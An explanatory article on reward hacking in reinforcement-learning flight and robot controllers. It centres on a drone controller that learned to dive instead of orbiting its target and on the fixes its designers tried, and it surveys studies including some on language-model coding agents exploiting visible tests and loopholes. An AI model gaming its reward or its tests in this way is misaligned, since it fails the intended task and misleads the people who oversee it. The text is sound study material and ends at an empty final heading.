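# Unintended behaviours that satisfy the reward in learned flight and robot controllers, and how they are corrected

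## How a learned controller gets its behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, a formula scores what happens, and a training procedure adjusts the controller so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Engineers use the method for drones, small aircraft and walking robots, where writing a good control rule by hand is hard. The formula captures only part of what they want, so a controller can earn a high score by flying or moving in a way nobody intended.

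Small fixed-wing drones can seldom lift a gimbal, the mount that lets a camera swivel on its own. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) explains that their builders fix the camera to the fuselage instead, so the whole aircraft has to manoeuvre to keep an object on the ground in view. In *Addressing Undesirable Emergent Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning UAS Ground Target Tracking*, Lehman, Hackett and Valasek trained a controller for this job in simulation at Texas A&M University. Their camera pointed sideways and was tilted 20 degrees down. A pilot would probably circle the object with the camera side facing in, and the three engineers hoped the controller would do the same, but they did not program it to. Its only instruction was a formula that scores how near the object is to the centre of the image, and the training procedure had to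 find a way of flying that scores well.

### States, actions and rewards

The aircraft's *state* is a full description of its situation at a given moment. Lehman and colleagues used twelve numbers: the object's horizontal and vertical position in the picture, and the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading, bank angle, pitch angle, rates of rotation about three axes, and the two angles at which it meets the air. When a controller receives only part of the state, that part is usually called an *observation*. An *action* is what the controller does next, here a setting for the elevator, throttle, aileron and rudder. States and actions differ between machines. *Learning to Fly* (2026), which trains a camera-guided quadrotor, also uses twelve inputs, but three give a compact cue to the target's location and nine describe the drone's own motion and tilt. Its four outputs are total thrust and three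 turning moments.

The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. In current work it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for a given state, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random from a learned distribution. For continuous controls such as a rudder, the network typically outputs an average setting for each control, and the action is that average plus random noise, according to OpenAI's tutorial *Key Concepts in RL*. The noise is useful during training because the controller has to vary its actions to find better ones.

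The *reward function* scores each moment. In the camera task it was

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{d}{d_{\text{corner}}}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the object's distance from the centre of the image, and $d_{\text{corner}}$ is the distance from the centre to a corner. An object dead centre earns 1, an object halfway to the corner earns 0.25, and an object in the corner earns nothing. Altitude is one of the twelve numbers in the state, but it does not appear in the reward. Neither does the shape of the flight path. Two flights that hold the object equally near the centre score equally, whatever else the aircraft is doing.

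Newer systems tend to use longer reward formulas. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), in which one aircraft chases another, rewards progress towards the target and adds a smaller reward for keeping it centred. It subtracts penalties for losing sight of the target, coming close to a stall and manoeuvring too hard. The designers set the weight on the centring term below 1 so that it would not override the pursuit. *Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target* (2025) started with two terms, one for keeping the target central and one for holding the right distance. Training with those two settled too early, so the designers added a third term for tracking over longer periods. In both systems, the terms and weights are the designers' estimates of what matters and how much.

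### From moments to a whole flight

Training consists of *episodes*, separate attempts that each begin afresh. What training maximises is the *return*, the reward summed over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return from step $t$ to the last step $T$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead rewards still matter. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. A common choice is 0.99, but its effect depends on how often the controller acts. Lehman and colleagues' aircraft originally received a new command 100 times a second. At that rate, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one second away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward five seconds away keeps less than 1%. An aircraft can need several seconds just to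 get into a turn, so a manoeuvre whose reward comes late can count for very little in the sum, even when it is what the designers want.

### How training changes the policy

The simplest family of training methods goes by the name of *policy gradient*. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* sets it out as a loop, which in plain words runs like this:

1. Let the policy fly an episode, and record every state, action and reward.
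2. Add up the rewards to get the return.
3. For each recorded action, work out which small change to the weights would make that action likelier in that state. Move the weights in that direction if the return was high, and away from it if the return was low.
4. Fly again with the altered policy.

In symbols, the weights $\theta$ change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)$$

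Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $R(\tau)$ is the return of the whole episode, $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the weights, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The designers influence this loop only through the reward function, the simulator and the rules for ending an episode, so an engineer who dislikes what the controller does in a training flight has to change one of these to correct it.

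Training can also settle on a behaviour that isn't the best available. Early on, the policy acts almost at random and tries many ways of flying. It typically becomes less random as training goes on, because the updates favour rewards already found. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* warns that this may trap the policy in a local optimum, a way of behaving that scores higher than every slight variation on it, though something quite different would score higher still.

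Scoring whole episodes makes every action in a successful flight more likely, including bad ones that the rest of the flight made up for. *Actor-critic* methods address this by training a second network, the *critic*, alongside the policy, which is called the *actor*. The critic estimates the *value* of a state, which is the expected return from there under the current policy. An action then gets credit only if it leads to a better return than the critic estimated. The difference between the two is the action's *advantage*.

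For example, suppose the critic rates the aircraft's current state at 40. The policy banks the aircraft slightly, receives a reward of 0.9, and reaches a state that the critic rates at 42. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the step was worth $0.9 + 0.99 \times 42$, or about 42.5, which is 2.5 more than the critic's original estimate. The update makes banking more likely in that situation and raises the critic's rating of the earlier state. The comparison uses the critic's estimate of future reward, so the update can happen before the episode ends. For the same reason, the policy shifts towards actions that the critic's current predictions favour, even when those predictions are wrong.

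Many actor-critic methods also store past experience in a *replay buffer*. Each entry holds a state, the action that followed, the reward, and the next state. Training draws batches from the buffer, so the same moment of flight can contribute to many updates. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this learning from "remembered transitions". The buffer contains actions that earlier versions of the policy chose, so only some algorithms can use it. One is Soft Actor-Critic, which Lehman and colleagues settled on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for Autonomous Tracking of Evasive Ground Target* describes Soft Actor-Critic as maximising both reward and the randomness of the policy, which counteracts the tendency to settle early.

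### Policies and planners

A policy learns which actions to take during training. In flight, it turns the current state into an action in one pass through the network, without predicting the consequences. *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, groups this with reflexes and habits and contrasts it with thinking, which uses a model of how the world responds to an action.

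A *planner* is a controller that uses such a model to choose its actions. At every step it simulates many possible sequences of actions from the present state and scores each simulated future with the reward function. It carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then repeats the search at the next step. Sampling planners, a common type, draw the candidate sequences at random. A planner needs far more computation during the flight than a policy does, but it needs no retraining when someone edits the reward function, because the next search uses the new version. A policy keeps the behaviour it learned from the old reward until further training changes its weights. A faulty reward misdirects both kinds of controller, because training and planning both favour actions that score highest.

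### Why training happens in simulation

Learning by trial and error involves many failures. As Bista points out, a real drone cannot crash thousands of times. Simulation makes this possible and lets many copies of the drone fly at once. *Learning to Fly* trains its quadrotor in parallel simulated environments partly because the copies gather experience much faster than a single aircraft could. Controllers trained in simulation can also work on real machines. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes one that flew a real aircraft about as well as a standard autopilot, with no further learning. To achieve this, its designers had to train it with a realistic delay in the controls and varied simulated dynamics.

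A simulator only approximates reality. Lehman and colleagues built theirs from flight tests of a small drone called the Anaconda, and it models how that aircraft responds to small disturbances around steady, level flight at about 21 metres per second. The simulation becomes less accurate as the aircraft gets further from that condition.

This is one reason for *termination conditions*, rules that end an episode early. In the camera task, an episode ends when the object leaves the picture or the aircraft exceeds set limits, most of which mark where the aircraft model stops being valid. The interception system ends an episode when the camera has lost the target for too many steps in a row.

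Ending an episode also affects which behaviour earns the highest return. Stanford University's *RL Basics* notes that a terminal state has a value of zero because no reward follows it. In the camera task, rewards are never negative, so ending early cannot increase the return. An aircraft collecting 0.9 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a further discounted return of about 90 ahead of it if it can keep going, but loses all of it if the object leaves the frame. Where penalties outweigh rewards, stopping early raises the return, so training can produce a controller that fails quickly.

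### When the score and the task come apart

The *intended task* is what the designers want done, and the *intended mode* is the way of flying or moving they have in mind, such as the orbit. An *unintended mode* is a repeatable way of flying or moving that earns a high return but that the designers did not want, such as diving at the object. A surprising behaviour does not count if the designers welcome it. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier flight test in which a learned controller gradually increased its distance from the target instead of circling back, so it lost no tracking time when the target did something unexpected. The human operator was surprised but pleased.

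*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means earning high reward through behaviour that fails the intended task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

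A *simulator exploit* works only because of an error or omission in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count such cases as specification gaming too, because they treat the training environment as part of the task's specification. When correcting a controller, it helps to distinguish simulator exploits from flaws in the reward by asking whether the same motion would still earn the reward under correct physics. A real arm can flip a real block, so a more accurate simulator would not fix that problem, and the reward needs changing. A slide that depends on faulty contact physics would no longer earn the reward once the simulator was corrected. A behaviour that exploits the reward can carry over to the real machine intact, while one that exploits the simulator is likely to break down there and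 leave a controller that cannot do the job.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed objective. They prefer to speak of loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues also trace these behaviours to a misspecified task rather than to the learning algorithm.

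Unwanted behaviour can be blamed on the reward only where the controller has optimised that reward correctly. A policy stuck in a local optimum may fly badly and also score worse than the intended behaviour would, in which case the reward may be sound. To distinguish the cases, Knox and colleagues compare the estimated return of the flight containing the unwanted behaviour with that of the same flight altered as little as possible to remove it. If the flight with the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If it scores lower, the reward ranks that pair correctly, and the training is the next thing to check.

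## Why a simple reward can be earned in several ways

A reward function gives the same score to any two moments in which the quantities it includes have the same values. The reward in the camera task therefore does not constrain altitude or flight path. Knox and colleagues, quoting an earlier paper on AI safety, write that leaving something out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their example is a self-driving car rewarded for progress towards its destination. That reward does not discourage violent acceleration, even if it makes the ride unpleasant.

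A reward can give the same score to behaviours that differ in important ways. Knox and colleagues consider scoring a car by the fraction of its route that it covers. A car that always stops halfway would then earn the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Finds A Way* that a household robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets.

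Different ways of flying probably seldom earn exactly the same reward, because the quantities the reward leaves out affect the ones it measures. For example, pitching or banking an aircraft with a fixed camera moves the picture. One way of flying will therefore usually score slightly higher than the others, and training keeps shifting the policy towards it, even if the aircraft loses a lot of altitude as a result. Where the difference in score is negligible, or the better behaviour is hard to discover, the policy can settle on whichever behaviour it finds first.

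These two routes to an unwanted behaviour can look the same to an observer. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a classroom tool, uses a small grid containing pits. Once the reward for falling into a pit exceeds about 7.8, the optimal policy is to end the episode in the nearest pit. With the reward set at 20, training found that policy in all ten runs. In another setting, the learned policy behaved the same way although the reward did not make it optimal, and the tool's designers at first mistook this for reward hacking. To distinguish the two cases, they had to compute the optimal policy and compare it with the learned one. This is easy on a small grid but usually impractical for an aircraft.

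### A worked example: dive or orbit

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an aircraft must choose between two ways of flying. A dive holds the object close to the centre of the picture and earns 0.9 per step, but after 400 steps the aircraft hits the ground and the episode ends, with no penalty. An orbit earns only 0.6 per step and can go on for ever. The aircraft cannot pull out of the dive once it has begun. With discount factor $\gamma$, the two returns are

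$$G_{\text{dive}} = 0.9\,\frac{1-\gamma^{400}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{orbit}} = \frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor | Return from the dive | Return from the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 88 | 60 |
| 0.999 | about 297 | 600 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy with the highest return crashes the aircraft. With a discount factor of 0.999, the orbit's return is twice the dive's, although the reward function and the aircraft are the same. The two returns are equal when $\gamma^{400} = 1/3$, a discount factor of about 0.9973.

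Without discounting, the dive earns 360 in total, and the orbit overtakes it after 600 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 600 steps away keeps only about a quarter of one percent of its weight, so the orbit's later advantage has almost no effect. A penalty for crashing is discounted in the same way. Four hundred steps ahead, it keeps less than 2% of its weight, so it would have to be about 1,600 to make the dive the worse choice.

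The time step also matters. Suppose the controller acts a tenth as often, so that the same dive takes 40 steps, while the reward per step and the discount factor of 0.99 stay the same. The dive is now worth about 30, and the orbit is still worth 60. An engineer who lowered the control rate to save computing power could reverse the ranking without changing the reward.

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar case in which a robot chooses between a loop that serves a printer and a loop that collects mail. The mail loop earns more reward in the long run, but the printer loop is optimal with any discount factor below about 0.80. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which every optimal policy is also the best in the long run.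 That threshold varies from problem to problem and can be arbitrarily close to 1, so a common value such as 0.99 is not guaranteed to exceed it.

The discount factor is therefore part of the task specification, though engineers often treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The designer, not the environment, sets the discount factor before training, and usually sees its effect only by training again with another value. They propose training policies for a range of discount factors at once and letting the user choose among the resulting behaviours. Published work often omits parts of the task specification. Of ten papers on learned driving that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

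Removing the discount does not always solve the problem, because a reward can favour a crash even without one. It also tends to make learning harder, which is why nearly all of those papers used a discount. In lecture slides titled *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a drive that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and then loses 1 for crashing. Its total is 3, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Knox and colleagues made the same comparison for nine published driving rewards, without discounting, and seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked.

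### Why two different rewards almost always conflict somewhere

The other two driving rewards correctly ranked crashing below staying parked, but they failed once the comparison involved risk. Even under the stricter of the two, driving would outscore staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do.

A simpler version in Knox's slides gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which ranks the three outcomes correctly. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 4, so it beats staying parked. Someone who considers a one-in-ten chance of crashing unacceptable might score a crash at −1,000 instead. The ranking of the outcomes would stay the same, but the policy would average −91, which is worse than staying parked.

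Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), turned this kind of disagreement into a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

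If the first reward captures what the designers want and the second is the *proxy*, the formula that training maximises, then switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy score but makes the behaviour worse. The pair of rewards is unhackable if no switch between two policies in the set has this effect. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may score two behaviours equally when the designers prefer one, but it never reverses their preference.

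One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is an unhackable proxy because no set of rooms that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The exact value of each room can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward that treats them as equal is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than the two combined.

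In this example the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. The condition for being unhackable is much stricter when every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is then unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it. A simplified proxy that is still useful for training but ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable.

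The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These counts are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. A reward function can be pictured as a tilted plane over these points, with its height giving each policy's score. If two reward functions have planes that tilt in even slightly different directions, some direction leads up one plane and down the other. When a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, small changes to those probabilities can move its point in any direction that the environment allows, so some nearby policy scores higher on one reward and lower on the other. This cannot happen if both planes tilt the same way or if one is flat.

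The argument requires a continuous region of policies, but the deterministic policies in a finite environment are separate points. For these policies, any true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently first become equal, which creates a tie without reversing any ranking.

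Considering only policies whose return is close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help. Each restriction still leaves a small continuous region of policies, so the original theorem applies. The result for nearly deterministic policies is a problem for learned controllers, because their actions often include a little random noise.

The theorem has limits as a guide to aircraft and robots. Skalse and colleagues prove it only for finite sets of states and actions, whereas altitude and joint angles vary continuously. They also call their definition strict, arguably too strict, because one misranked pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable. Training might never reach those policies, or their true returns might barely differ. In their words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The proof shows that a designer who shortens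 the reward cannot be certain that every increase in the score is harmless, but it does not estimate how often training goes wrong.

### What happens when the optimiser improves

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how often optimising a proxy reward first improves and then worsens performance on the true reward. They used small artificial environments such as grids and decision trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. Then they optimised each proxy increasingly strongly and measured the true return, which rose at first and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often engineers' rewards fail, but it does show that early improvement on the real task is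 weak evidence that more training will be safe.

Their explanation uses the same geometry. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners, and for any reward, a corner gives the highest return. As the proxy tilts away from the true reward, the best corner stays the same until a critical angle, beyond which another corner is best and the optimal behaviour changes abruptly. The optimal behaviour switches between the dive and the orbit just as abruptly at a discount factor of 0.9973.

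Karwowski and colleagues also report that short-sighted agents suffered milder declines. Their measure of true return uses the same discount factor as the proxy, so it also gives little weight to later consequences. The finding therefore does not contradict the dive example, where a low discount factor caused the trouble, and it offers little reassurance to designers who want an aircraft to stay in the air for an hour.

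In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published what Skalse and colleagues describe as the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking. Pan and colleagues wrote flawed proxy rewards by hand for simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They then made the learning agents more capable through larger networks, finer control over actions, less noise in the observations and longer training. Five of the nine settings produced reward hacking. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy return and a lower true return than less capable ones. In some cases, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour at a capability threshold and the true return dropped sharply, so testing only a weaker agent would have given little warning.

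Skalse and colleagues cite 2021 work in which better optimisation led a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah to cartwheel, a movement earlier training had not found. The cartwheel beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

More recent tests of whether capability increases exploitation have used language models, with mixed results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests and so had a smaller gap between the two. This is the opposite of the pattern that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt often found.

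One likely reason is that a coding agent also receives a written description of the job. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at inferring the design that the description and tests imply. A flight controller learns about the task only through the reward, so extra capability cannot help it infer what the designers left out.

Zhao and colleagues also gave agents more attempts to improve their programs, which is closer to optimising harder. The gap never disappeared, and it often widened among the worst cases. Keeping whichever version scored best on the visible tests hurt one of the three agents and helped another.

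Model size has no consistent effect on reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, still hacked 11.9% of the time. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in its coding environment appeared only in models above a certain size. Those models could also predict what the automatic evaluator would accept.

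Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games containing deliberate loopholes, and most of them used the loopholes more as the games got harder. When the intended solution is hard to reach, an exploit becomes a relatively easier way to earn the reward. The same could hold for a controller that has to master a long, coordinated turn before it earns any reward from an orbit, but none of these four studies tested a controller.

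### The same reward in a different environment

Whether a controller can exploit its reward also depends on the environment. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, although most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

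The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for just after they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players', and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

The points for targets would have been harmless in a slightly different game. If targets had stayed down after the first hit, circling would soon have stopped earning points. If the three targets had been far apart, the boat would have spent too long travelling between them. OpenAI attributes the exploit to how the game's designers laid out the targets, and nobody could have found it from the scoring rule alone. This is why the definition of a hackable pair refers to a particular environment.

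Some rewards can be collected by circling almost anywhere. In an example from Knox's slides, an agent has to reach a goal square on a grid. If each move towards the goal earns 1 and every other move earns nothing, the agent can step away and back indefinitely, collecting another point each time, and it earns more by never reaching the goal. A reward of −1 for every move until the goal removes this incentive, because the return is then minus the number of moves taken.

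In the dive and orbit example, the starting height determines which behaviour earns more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a dive from the original height lasts 400 steps and earns a discounted return of about 88, compared with 60 for the orbit. From a quarter of that height, the dive lasts about 100 steps and earns about 57, so the orbit becomes the better choice. The two returns are equal when the dive lasts about 109 steps. An engineer who trained only from low starting heights could see only orbits and not realise that the same reward favours a dive from higher up.

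## Flight behaviours that designers did not intend

Lehman and colleagues at Texas A&M wanted a simulated aircraft to orbit an object on the ground, but early versions of their controller repeatedly made it dive at the object instead. They changed the aircraft model, the reward, the learning algorithm and the commands. Most of the changes helped, but for a long time none produced an orbit.

### Why the dive was new

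The same laboratory had already built controllers for this job that did not dive. In *Intelligent Motion Video Guidance for Unmanned Air System Ground Target Surveillance*, Valasek, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) explain that one operator usually flies the aircraft while another points a swivelling camera. Their controller did both jobs with a fixed camera by commanding only the bank angle. It chose each command based on the current bank angle and the object's position in the picture.

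Later flight tests showed that a policy trained in simulation could track objects from a real aircraft. A further version kept learning during flight, and its aircraft unexpectedly edged away from the target, as mentioned earlier. Lehman and colleagues cite this as an example of good emergent behaviour.

A dive was hardly possible in the earlier work, because the designers held altitude and airspeed constant. *VSCL Students Present at 2026 AIAA SciTech Forum* (McQuinn, 2026), a laboratory news page, reproduces the abstract of Lehman and Valasek's 2023 journal article on the problem. According to the abstract, the earlier controllers had four state and action variables in total and the new one had 15, and this expansion let the agent exploit the earlier reward functions. A reward that ignored altitude did no harm until the policy gained control of the elevator and throttle and could change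 the altitude.

Engineers usually follow training by plotting the average reward and the average episode length, and both looked stable while the aircraft was diving. The reward curve was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it plots the same formula that the dive satisfies. Lehman and colleagues concluded that they had to change the environment until the scores reflected whether the behaviour was desirable. They also wanted to see the dive disappear from the records of individual flights.

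### A new aircraft model and an altitude penalty

The earlier controllers had not dived, so the team first suspected the larger set of controls and the aircraft model. They replaced their original model, the AV-8, a jet that can hover, with an aircraft in ordinary forward flight. The paper identifies the replacement as the MQ-9, a large surveillance drone, in one passage and as the Cessna 172, a light aeroplane, in another. The flying improved with the Cessna model, but the aircraft still spiralled down.

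The Cessna model treated pitching as independent of rolling and yawing, because published data seldom include the numbers that link them. In a real aircraft these motions affect each other, and a controller can learn to handle the interaction only if it is present in training. The team eventually moved to the Anaconda model, which includes it.

They also changed the reward to penalise large losses of altitude. The new formula was

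$$r = r_i - (w_1 h + w_2) + (w_1 h + w_2)\,H(h - 450)$$

where $r_i$ is the original reward for the object's position in the image, $h$ is the altitude, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. $H$ is a step function, which equals 1 when the altitude is above 450 and 0 when it is below. Above 450 the last two terms cancel and the aircraft earns the image reward alone. Below 450 only the penalty remains, and with suitable weights it grows in proportion to the height lost.

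The altitudes are evidently in feet, since the Anaconda model describes steady flight at 500 feet. The aircraft could therefore sink about 50 feet without losing any reward, a margin that Lehman and colleagues call a slack band. The earlier work fixed the altitude completely, but they left the aircraft some freedom to climb and descend because this helps it manoeuvre. They also tried other penalty shapes, but a linear penalty gave the simplest and most consistent responses.

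The penalty greatly reduced diving and spiralling. Its timing probably helped, because it begins as soon as the aircraft has used up its 50-foot allowance. A penalty for the crash itself comes later, so discounting can almost erase it.

Episodes were still shorter than the team wanted. The penalty could have contributed, because if it exceeded the image reward, ending the episode early would have given a higher total reward. The paper does not give the weights, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

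The average return went up even though the new term can only reduce the score of any particular flight, so the flights themselves must have changed. Lehman and colleagues presume that the aircraft kept the object nearer the centre while each episode lasted. The returns also varied a great deal between episodes, which led the team to look for a more stable learning algorithm.

### Four algorithms with similar curves

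They had been using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that learns a deterministic policy. They then compared it with TD3, a refinement of DDPG; TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy; and Soft Actor-Critic. They trained each algorithm three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

The curves for reward and episode length looked similar, but the aircraft flew very differently. Some TD3 agents cut the thrust immediately, while others trained with TRPO went straight to full thrust. All the DDPG agents moved the controls rapidly back and forth, a fault called ringing. The team kept Soft Actor-Critic because it had the least ringing, learned fastest at the start and produced the most stable final controller.

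One agent cut the engine and the other opened the throttle fully, and neither flew the intended orbit. Episodes lasted about 400 steps with every algorithm the team used, which is four seconds of flight at 100 commands a second. The average rewards, however, differed significantly between algorithms.

At its usual speed and height, the Anaconda could keep its sideways camera pointed straight at an object by banking about 10 degrees and circling it at a radius of about 270 metres. One lap would take about 80 seconds, so the average episode ended after about a twentieth of a lap. This is a rough calculation that ignores wind and the aircraft's pitch angle.

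The reward kept rising during training while episode length stayed the same. Lehman and colleagues took this as evidence that the reward did not represent their main goal, which was to track the object for a long time. Keeping it exactly centred was desirable but less important. Many flights still began to dive, then stopped short of the ground. The altitude penalty prevented these crashes but did not encourage the policy to orbit.

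The team then tested many other reward formulas, with various simplifications and penalties. These roughly doubled the average episode length, to about eight seconds, but the aircraft still did not orbit.

### A conventional controller underneath the policy

The next version of the policy commanded a forward speed, a pitch rate, a bank angle and a sideslip angle (how far the nose points to one side of the direction of travel), instead of setting the elevator, throttle, aileron and rudder directly. A conventional flight controller then converted these commands into control-surface movements and throttle settings.

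The team used a design known as an optimal nonzero setpoint controller. It relies on a linear model of the aircraft,

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx + Du$$

where $x$ is the aircraft's state, $u$ is the set of control settings, and $y$ is the set of quantities that the policy commands. Given a command $y_m$, the controller first finds a steady condition that satisfies it. This means finding a state $x^*$ and control settings $u^*$ for which nothing changes any further, so that $Ax^* + Bu^* = 0$, and the outputs equal $y_m$. It then steers the aircraft towards that condition with

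$$u = u^* - K(x - x^*)$$

The gain matrix $K$ sets how strongly the controls respond to an error. The designers choose it to minimise a running total of squared errors and squared control movements, so the aircraft approaches the commanded condition without violent corrections. For a linear model, the method guarantees that the aircraft eventually reaches the commanded values if there are no more of them than controls, and here there were four of each.

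This made the aircraft easier to fly but did not rule out a dive, because a policy can command a nose-down pitch rate and the controller will carry it out accurately. The average episode length rose from about 400 steps to about 1,350, or 13.5 seconds, which is still only a sixth of a lap.

### One command, given twice a second

The team then reduced the policy's four commands to one, the bank angle, and left the rest to the flight controller. In the example flight they show, the aircraft no longer dived. It began to circle the object but did not complete a full turn.

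This change returned the design to something like the laboratory's original, in which the policy also learned only a bank angle. The policy could no longer command a change of speed or pitch, so it was largely unable to dive, even if the reward favoured diving. Unlike in the early work, the simulation now included the aircraft's full motion and let the altitude vary.

The remaining difficulty was the delay between an action and its reward. At 100 commands a second, the policy had to command a turn for hundreds of consecutive steps before the reward increased. The team therefore reduced the rate to two commands a second, which earlier flight tests had suggested would be fast enough. This rate also performed well compared with 10, 5 and 0.5 commands a second.

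Combining the single command with the slower rate made the average episode 49 times as long, and the controller no longer flew into the ground in any of the tests. Lehman and colleagues trained these policies on stationary objects, but they also show the aircraft following an object that moves at random.

If the 49-fold increase is relative to the original four seconds, the average flight now lasted a little over three minutes:

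| Version of the controller | Average length in steps | Flight time | Laps of the 270-metre circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of throttle and surfaces, 100 Hz | about 400 | 4 seconds | 0.05 |
| The same, with revised rewards | about 800 | 8 seconds | 0.1 |
| Four commands to a flight controller, 100 Hz | about 1,350 | 13.5 seconds | 0.17 |
| Bank angle only, 2 Hz | about 390 | about 196 seconds | 2.5 |

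On this reading, the final controller issued about 390 commands per flight, almost as many as the first controller's 400, but each command lasted 50 times as long. A limit on the number of steps in an episode could explain the similar counts. They would also be expected if the main obstacle had been the number of good decisions the policy must make in a row.

A related study of a six-rotor drone, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for Autonomous Tracking of Evasive Ground Target*, supports that explanation. It also used a camera without a gimbal and a reward based on the object's position in the image. Faster command rates made the tracking worse, which the paper attributes to the policy having to get more consecutive actions right. As a crude illustration, suppose each command has a 99% chance of being good enough. Over two seconds, all of them will be good enough 96% of the time at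 2 Hz, but only 13% of the time at 100 Hz.

### Which change removed the dive?

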